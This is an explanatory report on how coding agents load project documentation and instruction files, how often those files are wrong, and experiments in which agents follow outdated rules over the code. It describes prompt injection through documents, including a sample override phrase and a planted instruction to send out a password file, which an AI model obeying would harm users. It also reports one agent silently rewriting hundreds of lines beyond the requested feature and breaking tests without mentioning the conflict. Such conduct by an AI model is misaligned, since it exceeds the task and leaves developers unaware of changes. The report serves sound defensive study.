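# Wrong and Poisoned Project Documentation as a Risk for Coding Agents

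## How coding agents read a project's documentation

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task a developer requests, such as adding a discount field to an invoice. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are examples. An agent starts with little information about a project, so it relies on the documentation for build instructions, the location of the software's parts and the team's conventions. Some documentation is wrong because developers changed the code without updating the text, and occasionally someone deliberately adds a false or hostile line. An agent may act on a doubtful line that a person might ask a colleague about.

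The language model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, does everything else. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual tools: running shell commands, searching the web, and reading, creating or changing files. The harness assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model, which returns a request to use a tool, for example to open the file `billing.py`. The harness checks that the user's permission settings allow this, opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a report with no tool request.

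On any turn, the model has only this assembled text, which developers call the context, and the general knowledge it kept from training. Soldani (2026) points out in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that being able to open a file on disk does not in itself give the model the file's contents. A wrong document therefore has no effect until its text enters the context, and the way it enters affects how much weight the model gives it.

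### What the documents are for

Most project documentation is older than coding agents and was written for people. A README is the first page a visitor sees, and it describes the project and explains how to install and start it. A runbook gives the steps for operating live software, such as deploying a new version or restoring a database from backup. Design notes record why the developers chose one design over the alternatives.

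Instruction files are newer and are written for agents. The best-known format is AGENTS.md, a plain text file in a fixed place in the repository (the project's folder together with its history of changes). Gloaguen and colleagues say such files were formalised in August 2025. The format's website describes AGENTS.md as a README for agents, with build steps, test commands and conventions that would clutter the README meant for people. The site's sample file includes the commands for installing dependencies and running tests, and style rules such as single quotes and no semicolons. AGENTS.md has no required fields. If it lists test commands, the agent will try to run them and fix any failures before it finishes.

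According to the AGENTS.md website, more than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, a figure that Gloaguen and colleagues repeated in early 2026. The count excludes private company repositories and has probably grown since. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now maintains the format. Claude Code has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md, and when a user runs its `/init` command, the agent looks through the code and drafts the file, so the first author of an instruction file may be an agent.

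### Two routes into the model

When a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder, the harness looks for instruction files, joins their contents and places them in a user message before the developer has typed anything. The developer's own request will arrive in the same kind of message. The message with the files comes directly after the system prompt, which is the standing text written by the agent's maker. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces the preamble that Claude Code puts before the files, which ends with the instruction "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI also puts the files in a user message, with a heading that gives the project's path and a tag that marks the contents as instructions, but it doesn't use the emphatic wording.

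READMEs, runbooks and source code usually enter the context only when the agent opens the file or a search returns it. The harness then sends the contents back as tool output, in the same form as test results or the text of a web page. A document that enters the context this way is a retrieved document. The agent may well read it closely and use it, but as text it found, whereas an instruction file appears to come from the user, even if the user has never looked at that file.

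How a document reaches the model depends on the harness and its settings, and the type of document determines only the default. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes an import syntax that can change this default. If a CLAUDE.md contains `@README`, Claude Code expands the whole README in place when the session starts, so text written for human visitors reaches the model as an instruction. Imported files can import other files, up to four steps deep. Conversely, if a harness does not load AGENTS.md automatically and the agent finds the file while exploring, its contents arrive as tool output.

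The text an agent sees can also differ slightly depending on how it reads the file. Claude Code strips block-level HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md before loading it, so that maintainers can leave each other notes. If the agent opens the same file with its reading tool, it sees the comments.

### Where instruction files sit and how they combine

Under the AGENTS.md convention, the main file sits at the root of the repository, and large projects can put more files in subfolders. OpenAI's main repository had 88 of these files when the convention's website was written. If two files conflict, the agent should follow the one closest to the file it is editing, but an explicit request from the user overrides them all.

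How an agent loads these files depends on the harness. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes the procedure for Codex. In each folder on the path to the working directory, Codex looks for a file named `AGENTS.override.md`, then for `AGENTS.md`, then for any other names the user has configured, and it takes at most one file per folder. It joins the files from the root downwards. The user can keep a personal file in the Codex home folder that applies to every project. Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Because it starts at the root, the files it leaves out are probably the most specific ones.

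Claude Code loads files from broad to narrow scope. It starts with any policy file that an organisation's administrators have installed for everyone on a machine, then loads the developer's personal file, the project's `CLAUDE.md` and a private `CLAUDE.local.md` for one person's notes on one project. At startup, it loads the files in the working directory and every folder above it. It adds a subfolder's file when the agent works on something in that subfolder.

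The terms "wins" and "overrides" overstate what both products do with conflicting instructions. Neither harness deletes the lower-priority instruction, so the model receives both and has to reconcile them. Codex puts the closer file later in the combined text, and OpenAI gives that position as the reason it takes priority. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory rules, and it describes the files as context rather than enforced configuration. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, a developer has to use a permission rule or a hook, which is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point.

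Products also differ in which files they load. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2026) lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and GitHub's own formats among the files that its agent accepts. Claude Code loaded only CLAUDE.md until version 2.1.277, on 18 September 2026. According to the announcement quoted in Sarajčić's *I don't want AGENTS.md* (2026), it now uses AGENTS.md where a folder has no CLAUDE.md. Soldani checked the behaviour against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026 and found that, by default, if a project relies on AGENTS.md and one developer adds a private `CLAUDE.local.md`, Claude Code stops loading AGENTS.md for that developer without warning. Two developers can therefore work on the same code with agents that have read different instructions. A setting makes Claude Code load both files.

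### What survives a long session

The context has a limited size. When a session approaches the limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the conversation with a summary. Claude Code then rereads the CLAUDE.md at the project's root from disk and restores it in full. Retrieved documents and instruction files from subfolders remain only to the extent that the summary covers them. The subfolder files are loaded again only when the agent next accesses a file they apply to.

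According to Anthropic, Claude Code re-reads up to five of the other files it has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), only its path is restored. A README that the agent opened an hour earlier, or a module it read but didn't change, may remain only as a phrase in the summary.

The harness rereads the root file after every compaction, which gives a false line in that file an advantage over the evidence against it. The line returns word for word, while the agent's discovery that the code does something else returns only if the summary includes it. For the same reason, a developer who corrects the root file mid-session can expect the correction to reach the agent at the next compaction.

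### The instruction hierarchy

The two routes matter because makers train their models to treat messages from each one differently. Everything in the context is text, so a sentence on a web page can look exactly like a command from the user. An attacker can exploit this by placing commands where an agent will read them, which is called prompt injection. In the crudest version, the attacker adds a line such as "Ignore your previous instructions" to a page.

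Model makers try to counter hostile instructions by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system and user messages above text that tools return. Xu and Wu note that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, gives tool output no authority of its own. A training dataset released in 2026 reinforces the ranking. An agent with this training should summarise a hostile web page without following its commands.

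Where no instruction covers a matter, agents still act on what their tools return, for example by carrying out the steps that an error message suggests. They could hardly work otherwise, since a user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to find the steps in the README and follow them. The same behaviour makes attacks through README files possible.

The hierarchy ranks text by who may instruct the model, regardless of whether the text is accurate. A year-old sentence about the code can therefore rank as a user's instruction, above the code itself, which reaches the model as tool output. Xu and Wu say agents tend to follow an outdated instruction file over the code because of this ranking. Each part of the ranking is sensible on its own, as they say. Instruction files rank high so that a team's conventions take effect, and tool output ranks low because nobody wants text on a web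 page to control the agent.

The ranking also does little against a hostile line inside an instruction file. The harness has already given that line the user's rank.

### Rules and descriptions

Instruction files contain both rules and descriptions. A rule states what the agent should do, such as "run the tests before committing" (committing means recording a change in the project's history). A description states how the project works, such as "we log with print", meaning that the program reports its progress with Python's `print` function. An agent can check whether a description is true by reading the code. A rule can be foolish, or the team may have abandoned it, but the agent can't refute it by reading the code because a rule isn't true or false.

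In real files the grammar often hides the difference. Here is an invented instruction file for a small parcel-tracking program:

```
# Parcel tracker

- Database migrations live in db/migrations/.
- Never edit files in vendor/.
- Run `make test` before committing.
- Log with print().
```

The line about migrations is a description, so an agent can check it by listing the folder. Nothing in the code contradicts the line about `vendor/`, which is a rule.

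The line "Log with print()" is both a description and an instruction. When the team wrote it, every module used `print`, and the team wanted newcomers to use it too. If the team later moves all the modules to Python's `logging` library but forgets to update the file, the description becomes false, but the line still reads as an instruction. An agent that opens the modules sees that they don't match the file, but it can't tell from the mismatch alone which is out of date. The team may have forgotten to update the line, or it may have just decided to go back to `print` and not yet changed the modules. The agent could check the project's history to compare the date of the line with the date the modules changed.

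The line about tests states a rule, but it also assumes that the project has a command called `make test`. If someone replaces that command, the team still wants tests run before every commit, but running `make test` produces an error. A sensible reader keeps the rule and looks for the new command.

A rule can also be right for one agent and wrong for another. Sarajčić opposes AGENTS.md altogether because an agent that writes code and an agent that reviews it have different jobs, and instructions suited to the writer can give the reviewer the writer's assumptions.

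### Four ways for a line to be bad

The simplest case is a stale line, which was true when written but became false when the code changed. "Log with print()" in the story above is one example. For a real one, saved copies of Anthropic's documentation page on CLAUDE.md from before version 2.1.277 contain the sentence "Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, not AGENTS.md", which was correct until September 2026. The gradual growth of such mismatches between documentation and code is called drift.

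A claim can also be wrong from the start. The author may misremember a folder name, copy a file from another project without adapting it, or let an agent draft the file and not notice that the agent guessed. Searching the project's history for the change that made the claim false will find nothing, because the claim was never true.

An injected falsehood is a false factual claim that someone deliberately placed in a document. For instance, an attacker might change a setup guide so that it names the wrong software package. The agent still tries to do what the user asked, but it relies on the false claim. A planted instruction is a command that an attacker placed in a document to make an agent act for the attacker, for instance by sending a password file to an outside address. The command diverts the agent from the user's task or adds something to it.

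Planted instructions, injected falsehoods and stale descriptions call for different defences. The instruction hierarchy is aimed at planted instructions that arrive as tool output. An injected falsehood may contain no command, so a model can respect the hierarchy and still believe it. Comparing a document with the code can expose a false description, whether stale or injected, if the code holds the answer. The comparison is little help with a planted instruction, which contains no description to check. A stale line and an injected falsehood can have identical wording, so a reader needs the line's provenance (the record of who wrote it, when, and through what review) to tell them apart.

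### Who writes the documents and whose agent reads them

The people who can change a document are often not the people whose agents will act on it. The table shows the usual arrangement, using Claude Code as the example for instruction files.

| Document | Who can change it | Whose agent receives it | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation's policy file | Administrators | Every user's on the machine | As an instruction |
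| Personal instruction file | The developer | That developer's, in every project | As an instruction |
| Project's AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | Maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | That of anyone who works in a copy of the repository | As an instruction |
| README and design notes in the repository | The same people | The same agents, if they open the file | As tool output |
| Runbook on a company wiki | Often any employee with editing rights | That of any colleague who connects it to the wiki | As tool output |
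| README of an outside package | The package's maintainers | That of any developer who uses the package | As tool output |

Claude Code also writes its own notes during sessions, called auto memory, and loads the start of them into each new session. Soldani observes that nothing reviews an entry before a later session uses it.

The harness gives the project's instruction file the same authority as the user's own words, although in an open-source project the user may never have met the people who wrote it. When someone downloads an unfamiliar repository and starts an agent in it, the agent in effect treats strangers' instructions as part of the user's request.

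When a project's CLAUDE.md imports a file from outside the working directory, Claude Code lists the file and asks for approval the first time because, Anthropic says, other people can commit files to a shared project. The developer's personal file normally needs no such approval. Anthropic's Code Review service, which comments on proposed changes, takes its instructions from REVIEW.md. According to Soldani, it uses only the copy on the branch that the change would join, so contributors cannot rewrite the instructions for reviewing their own changes. An ordinary local session has no equivalent protection for CLAUDE.md. The harness loads the file from disk, so a developer who checks out a contributor's branch and starts the agent there gets the contributor's version.

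## How often project documentation is wrong

To estimate how much documentation is wrong, researchers download many projects, extract statements that a program can test, and compare each one with the code and its history. The estimate depends on which statements they extract and on whether they count wrong statements or projects that contain at least one. Two 2026 studies of instruction files report 2.2% and 23%, which do not contradict each other.

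### Older work on comments and READMEs

Before coding agents, much of this research dealt with comments, the notes programmers write inside code. Wen, Nagy and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, traced 1.3 billion small changes through the histories of 1,500 software systems. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) summarises an earlier study of eight systems. In six of them, more than 90% of comment changes accompanied a change to the code they describe. This figure covers only comments that changed, so it leaves out code changes after which someone should have edited a comment but didn't. The 2024 paper also used GPT-3.5 to detect mismatches, and found that inconsistent changes were around 1.5 times more likely than consistent ones to lead to a commit that introduces a bug.

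Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) studied READMEs and wiki pages in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*. Their program, DOCER, extracts the names of functions, variables, classes and files from a document. It counts how often each name occurred in the code when someone last edited the document and how often it occurs now. If the count has fallen to zero, DOCER flags the reference as outdated. In Google's glog project, for example, a developer renamed `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE` in June 2018, but an installation page in the wiki kept the old name.

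Tan and colleagues ran DOCER on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of the 918 projects with references it could match to code, 28.9% had at least one outdated reference, although only 3.9% of all references were outdated. The outdated references had been that way for 4.7 years on average. 82.3% of the 800 projects whose full histories were checked had contained an outdated reference at some point.

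Some references flagged as outdated are false alarms. Tan and colleagues reported apparently outdated references in 15 active Google projects. Four projects responded positively, four called the report a false positive and seven had not replied. In one of the rejected cases, developers had removed a build option from the code, but users with several versions of Python installed still needed the advice about it.

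### Names that have disappeared from the code

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, applied DOCER to instruction files. "Context rot" is their name for drift in such files. They took a public collection of instruction files, removed the ones that were empty or only pointed to another file, and drew a random sample of 356 repositories with 612 files. They checked each file in four steps:

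1. DOCER's text patterns pick out everything in the current file that looks like a name from the code.
2. The program searches for each name in the code as it stood when the team first committed the instruction file. It skips READMEs and instruction files, which could otherwise confirm their own claims.
3. The program repeats the search in the current code.
4. A name that was present at the first commit and is absent now counts as stale. The program discards a name that was absent both times.

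The patterns matched 29,454 candidate references, of which 18,048 existed in the code at the first commit. Of these, 230 (1.27%) had since disappeared, affecting 82 repositories, or 23.0% of those studied (95% interval 18.8% to 27.2%). Half of the affected repositories had a single stale reference, and the most in any repository was 20. For instance, the AGENTS.md of the project mistral.rs named a conversion script that no longer existed.

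One of the two researchers inspected 50 of the 230 flagged names by hand and found 32 real errors, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear cases. The false alarms came from patterns that also match ordinary English words. If the same proportions hold for all 230, about 147 are real, or 0.8% of the references. The effect on the 23.0% of repositories counted as affected is harder to work out, because a repository with several flags can lose one and still count. If the false alarms are spread evenly, the share of repositories with a real stale name is between 15% and 23%.

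The method also misses errors. If a developer adds a function after the first commit, mentions it in the instruction file and later deletes the function, the name fails step 2 and the program discards it. The program also discards names that were wrong from the start, for the same reason. Tan and colleagues had used the document's last edit as the starting point, which avoids part of this problem but misses references that were already outdated at that edit. Treude and Baltes call their 23.0% "a feasibility signal rather than a precise prevalence", which seems right.

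### Paths to files and folders

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) tested a narrower kind of statement in many more projects, and estimated how many of the apparent errors were real. They examined 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. They focused on path claims, which are mentions of files or folders in the repository, such as "API handlers live in src/server/routes/". A program collected paths written as code and paths in folder diagrams, leaving out web addresses, placeholders and common build folders. It then checked whether each path existed in the project in early 2026. A path counted as existing if it matched the end of a longer path, since some instruction files describe one package inside a larger repository.

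The program found 41,090 path claims in the instruction files and could not locate 2,182 of the paths, or 5.3%. Many of these were harmless, such as sample paths or files that the build process generates. Ghimire therefore reviewed a random sample of 180 missing paths. A language model proposed labels and pointed to evidence, which Ghimire checked before deciding. In 76 cases (42%), the text wrongly presented the path as an existing part of the repository. Multiplying 5.3% by 0.42 gives the estimate that 2.2% of path claims are real errors, with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 2.6%.

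In the same projects, an estimated 3.5% of the paths in READMEs were wrong (2.7% to 4.6%). The program failed to find a larger share of README paths, 12.2%, but only 29% of the sampled cases were real errors, because READMEs often show paths in the user's own project. Ghimire and Damian treat the two kinds of document as about equally accurate. READMEs also contain far fewer paths, and only 521 of them contained any.

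An estimated 56% of the real errors in instruction files were there from the start. Some named folders from a planned layout that nobody built, and others seem to have been made up. The other 44% were lines that had been correct until someone moved or deleted the file they named.

Ghimire and Damian replayed the history of 44,732 claims that were correct when written to see how they go stale. Of these, 1,151 (2.6%) referred to paths that later disappeared. Developers had corrected or removed 706 of the 1,151 (61%) by the end of the observation period. They fixed roughly 430 in the same commit that moved the code, so those claims were never false in a committed version of the project. Developers who did not fix a claim at once tended to leave it, and the 445 uncorrected claims had been wrong for a median of 59 days.

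About one in 100 claims goes stale each month, so a file with 12 paths would have one go stale roughly every eight months. Of the stale claims for which the authors could date the path's removal, half had lost their path within 20 days of being written. They conclude that claims go stale early rather than gradually, perhaps because the code is still being reorganised when the file is written. But they followed the typical file for only 67 days, so they had little chance to observe gradual staleness.

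### Rules that the code already breaks

Ghimire and Damian also tested dependency rules, which state what one part of a program may import (load and use). A keyword search produced 1,645 candidate sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted them and rewrote each rule in terms of folders so that a program could check it, and Ghimire reviewed every translation. This left 184 rules from 115 projects. An ordinary program then read the import statements in the code as it stood on the day each rule was written.

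It reported that the code already broke 51 of the rules on that day, and human review confirmed 33 of them, or 18% of the 184. The true number is probably higher, because 5 of the 40 passing rules that the authors rechecked had a missed violation. Only 4 rules held at first and failed later.

In many cases, the team knew that the code already broke a rule when they wrote it, even though the mismatch looks like a serious documentation error. One file tells agents not to import the interface library MUI because "we are actively removing it". The code had 132 such imports when the team wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the observation period. The rule describes the design the team is working towards. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every import that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

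Such a rule tells agents to write new code differently from the old code. It isn't stale, because it never described the existing code. An agent that imitated the existing modules would add another MUI import and undo some of the team's work, whereas with a stale line, imitating them would be the right choice.

The project's history can help to distinguish a stale line from an intended design. Code that contradicts a stale line is newer than the line, while code that contradicts an intended design is usually older than the rule. Dates do not always settle the question, however. Another project forbids the `encoding/json` library in business code, which imported it 107 times when the rule was written and still had 107 imports at the end. The team may be applying the rule only to new code, or it may have given up on the change. Ghimire and Damian recommend that a file state the goal, the current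 exceptions and the direction of change, which would spare the agent from guessing.

### How 23% and 2.2% fit together

Treude and Baltes's 23.0% is a share of repositories, and Ghimire and Damian's 2.2% is a share of individual claims. A project with many claims has many chances to contain a wrong one. Dividing 41,090 claims by 3,346 projects gives about 12 per project. If each claim has a 2.2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that a project has at least one wrong claim is

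1 − 0.978^12 ≈ 0.23

or about 23%.

The close match is partly luck, because errors are not independent. Moving one folder can make several lines wrong at once, and errors build up in neglected files but not in well-kept ones. Both studies contain evidence of this clustering. Treude and Baltes checked about 51 references per repository and found 1.27% of them stale. From those figures, the same formula predicts that 48% of repositories would be affected, twice what they observed. From Ghimire and Damian's raw figure of 5.3% missing paths, it also predicts about 48% of projects, but only 28% had a missing path. Therefore, probably fewer than 23% of projects have a path that is really wrong.

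The studies also measured different things. Treude and Baltes looked for many kinds of names, including functions and libraries, and counted only those that had been in the code at the first commit. Ghimire and Damian looked only at paths, and more than half of the real errors they found had never been correct. The calculation shows that a low error rate per claim can produce a high rate per repository, but it does not show that either study confirms the other.

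The error rate per claim is the better guide for an agent about to use a path from an instruction file, and by that measure the file is usually right. The error rate per repository matters more to a team deciding whether to check its file, because even one wrong line reaches the agent in every session.

### How often teams edit the files

Edit histories provide indirect evidence, since a file that nobody edits isn't updated when the code changes. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied private repositories at 27 companies and found that, in 441 repositories, 73.8% of AI configuration files were never modified after the first commit. Xu and Wu repeat this figure.

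The 73.8% figure is a weak guide to how a company treats its main CLAUDE.md. The original paper's full sample was 441 repositories, but only 217 of them had any AI configuration file that the researchers accepted as valid, and the findings on edit history come from 196 repositories over about 14 months. The files include tool settings, reusable commands and definitions of specialised agents, as well as instruction files. By the paper's averages, 38 heavily configured repositories account for more than half of all the files.

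Studies of public projects found much more editing. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories and found that developers had edited between 59% and 67% of them after creation, depending on the product. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, surveyed 22,854 popular and active repositories, counting the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md at a repository's root as one set of instructions. Developers had edited 81.8% of these sets after creating them. Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, took one file from each of 100 popular repositories and found that 24 had only one commit.

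| Study | Files counted | Share with no later edit |
|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | All AI configuration files in company repositories | 73.8% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | AGENTS.md | 40.6% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | CLAUDE.md | 33.0% |
| Ghimire and Damian | Instruction files in five formats | 38% |
| dos Santos and colleagues | AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 100 popular repositories | 24% |
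| Zarzycki | AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md taken together | 18.2% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of projects. Zarzycki included only repositories with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and a change within the previous 90 days, and people who maintain such projects well are likely to maintain the instruction files too. None of these studies adjusts the share for the age of the files, although a new file has had little time to change.

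An unedited file may still be accurate. In Ghimire and Damian's sample, 38% of the files had no later edit, yet about 98% of all path claims were right. Frequent edits don't necessarily remove old mistakes, because developers mostly add to these files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled 100 later commits by hand and found that 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones and only 19 removed any.

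A "configuration smell" is a warning sign of poor practice, and dos Santos and colleagues found at least one of their six smells in 91 of the 100 files. Most of these smells have little to do with accuracy. The most common was repeating style rules that a formatting tool already enforces, and another was a file of 200 lines or more. The 24 single-commit files are more relevant to accuracy, since all of those projects had continued to change their code, two of them with more than 1,500 further commits. The researchers also confirmed 16 cases of conflicting instructions. The file for the project inkline, for instance, gives the location for new components as `packages/ui/components` under one heading and `packages/components` under another.

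Agents now write many of the code changes that can make documentation stale. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (De Michele and Tantithamthavorn, 2026) analysed 29,669 pull requests that agents opened between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without changing any documentation file. The share was 77.5% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does).

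De Michele and Tantithamthavorn call this drift, but they did not check whether any document had become wrong. Many code changes need no new documentation, and their method counts an unrelated changelog edit as an update. They also had no comparable data for human developers, so the figure can't show that agents are worse. Newer tools address the problem directly. For example, the tool in *READU* (2026) checks code changes against the README and proposes repairs.

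### What repository mining cannot show

A program can only check statements that it can look up, and much of an instruction file is ordinary prose. Xu and Wu describe two errors from 2026. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the Codex repository instructed agents to update a document that no longer existed, which a path checker could have caught. For 13 days after Supabase moved its dashboard from version 18 of the React library to version 19, its instructions for agents still gave the version as 18. A path checker would have missed this error because the sentence didn't name a missing file.

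Documentation can also give outdated advice about a name that still exists in the code. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) describes such a case in youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. Its README told users to update with `youtube-dl -U` when getting a recent fix required a different procedure. A search for names missing from the code won't catch this error as long as the `-U` option remains. Even with a language model and a human reviewer to interpret dependency rules, Ghimire and Damian could turn only 176 of the 357 sentences that stated a rule into checks.

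The samples leave out most private documentation. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had access to company repositories, but they studied which files existed and when they changed, not whether the contents were true. Company wikis and runbooks are often kept outside the repository, so none of these error rates covers them. There is no good reason to assume a private runbook is as accurate as the folder list in a popular open-source project.

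The error rates also count a wrong path the same way whether it was an honest mistake or an injected falsehood. A check that looks only for missing names or paths will not catch a false sentence that names only real files.

Mining repositories also can't show how a wrong line affects an agent. Ghimire and Damian compared 7,480 commits made after a dependency rule was in place. Commits with visible signs of an agent's help broke a rule in 0.29% of cases, against 0.16% for the others. That difference rests on 14 violations, and they estimate that a firm answer would take about 54,000 commits. A commit also doesn't record whether the agent had read the rule or what else was in its context. To find out whether agents follow outdated lines, researchers have to run agents with a known error in the documentation, as *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) does with three stale instructions from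 real repositories.

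## Experiments in which the instruction file contradicts the code

Coding conventions suit these experiments because a program can work equally well under either of two conventions, and a script can detect from the new code which one the agent chose. Between August and October 2026, three groups of researchers paired a written rule with existing code that did the opposite, then had agents extend the code. The agents nearly always followed the written rule, even when it was the worse choice, though it is less certain why.

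### Forty projects with an outdated file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Each project's code follows consistent conventions, and its instruction file prescribes the opposite ones. To add the feature, the agent has to choose between the code's conventions and the file's on four or five points, such as whether to report progress with `print` or the `logging` library. The request describes only what the feature should do.

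There are 16 kinds of choice, and each appears in 11 or 12 projects. An agent that uses `logging` by default would seem to follow any instruction file that prescribes `logging`. To control for such defaults, the file prescribes each option in about half of the projects where the choice occurs, so an agent that always used its defaults would match the file about half the time.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each worked on every project four times, twice with the project's instruction file alone and twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs in total. They worked unattended, and the harness approved file edits automatically. A script classified each choice as matching the project's instruction file, the existing code or neither. Claude Opus 5.5 checked whether each final reply mentioned a conflict between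 the file and the code, with the condition hidden. The researchers also restored the original tests, undoing any edits by the agent, and ran them along with new tests for the feature.

One of the projects manages an inventory. Its instruction file says to report warnings and status messages with `print()`, but the module `inventory.py` contains this line:

```python
logger.info("received %d of %s at %s", quantity, sku, location)
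```

The `print()` rule is in the context from the start, and the `logging` line enters it as tool output when the agent opens the module. Without the extra sentence, Claude Code wrote the new feature with `print()` and mentioned in its final reply that the existing code uses `logging`. The feature worked, but the program now reported its status in two ways. With the extra sentence, Claude Code used `logging` and listed the conflicts it had found.

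Across all runs without the extra sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the outdated file, and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code's choices matched the file 86.4% of the time, and Codex CLI's 93.9%. In 14 of the 16 kinds, both agents followed the file more than half the time. In the other two, money and configuration, Claude Code followed it less than half the time. Strong habits alone would hold the figure to about half, so they may explain part of this.

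The two agents differed more in what they told the user. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs matched the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules that use `logging` and other conventions and said they "go against CLAUDE.md", so it took the code to be at fault. Codex CLI mentioned a conflict in only 2 of its 80 replies. In 60 runs, it followed the file without mentioning the conflict.

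In the other 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file. Xu and Wu counted a run as a rewrite if it removed at least 20 lines from existing Python files. The median rewrite removed 198 lines from nine files. The original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In the kanbanlite project, for example, AGENTS.md prescribed string constants, while `model.py` defined an enumeration (a fixed set of named values) called `Column`. Codex CLI replaced the enumeration with strings. The original tests failed because they import `Column`, which no longer existed. Any other program that imported it would also have failed.

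It is harder to say that the agents were wrong to prefer the file, because the projects, as the paper describes them, contain no clue about which source is older. An agent would see the same conflict in a project whose team had adopted a new convention but not yet converted the old code, like the one that was removing the MUI library. Claude Code's behaviour would suit that team well, but Codex CLI's would suit it less, because few teams want a request for one feature to trigger an unannounced rewrite of nine files.

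### One added sentence

The extra sentence instructs the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. This precedence rule is in the user's personal file, so it applies to every project, and nobody has to find the outdated line first.

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
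|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that name a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrite existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that pass all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

With the sentence, 658 of 720 choices (91.4%) matched the code, an increase of 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9). The interval comes from resampling whole projects, since choices within one project are likely to go the same way. All 17 test failures in runs without the sentence came from rewrites by Codex CLI, so the sentence improved test results only by preventing those rewrites. Runs with the sentence also took slightly less time and fewer tool calls.

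That is a large effect for one line of text. But the instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, so the experiment could only show the benefit of putting code first. In a project with a deliberate new convention, the same line might lead the agent to copy code the team wants to replace.

### A wrong standard compared with no standard

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents do with a correct conventions file, a wrong one and no file. The comparison is relevant to teams that might consider deleting a file they suspect is out of date. The test project's `STYLE.md` has ten rules for handlers, the functions that each deal with one kind of request. The rules cover matters such as log formatting, time zones and function names. Each rule can take two forms, one of which the researchers consider better practice.

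A script in the project gives the agent twelve tasks, showing each one only after the agent completes the previous one. Each task requires a new handler with different logic. In earlier designs, agents read everything at the start and generated all the answers with one shell command. The researchers ran ten trials in each of three conditions and measured the share of decisions in which the agent used the better form.

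| What the agent has | Decisions scored | Better form |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agrees with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| No standard, only code that shows the better form | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that prescribes the worse form, and code that shows the better one | 1,195 | 0% |

The 100% and 0% results held in every trial. In the third condition, the agents had the same good code to imitate as in the second, but because of the wrong standard they imitated it less than a third of the time.

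Following a wrong standard can affect more than style. The existing code stored money as whole numbers of cents, but the wrong standard prescribed floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions. The agents followed the standard and divided money into floating-point amounts. This format can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004, whereas 10 cents plus 20 cents is exactly 30 cents. Such a rounding error can be harder for a reviewer to notice than a stray `print`, and may go undetected until the accounts don't balance.

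Claude Code was more resistant to bad rules about money in the 40-project experiment. The difference may come from the model or the tasks. An appendix to Mohammadi and colleagues' paper indicates that each task included an instruction to reread the standard, which would have reinforced a bad rule.

A related experiment from the same paper varied how many of the ten rules contradicted the code. Across 39 trials, with three models in one harness and another agent in a second harness, the agents followed the standard on every decision where it conflicted with the code. This held with four contradictions and with ten, and whether the standard prescribed the better or the worse form. The agents also kept following the rules that the code did not contradict. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, but selective analysis is unlikely to explain a result with no exceptions.

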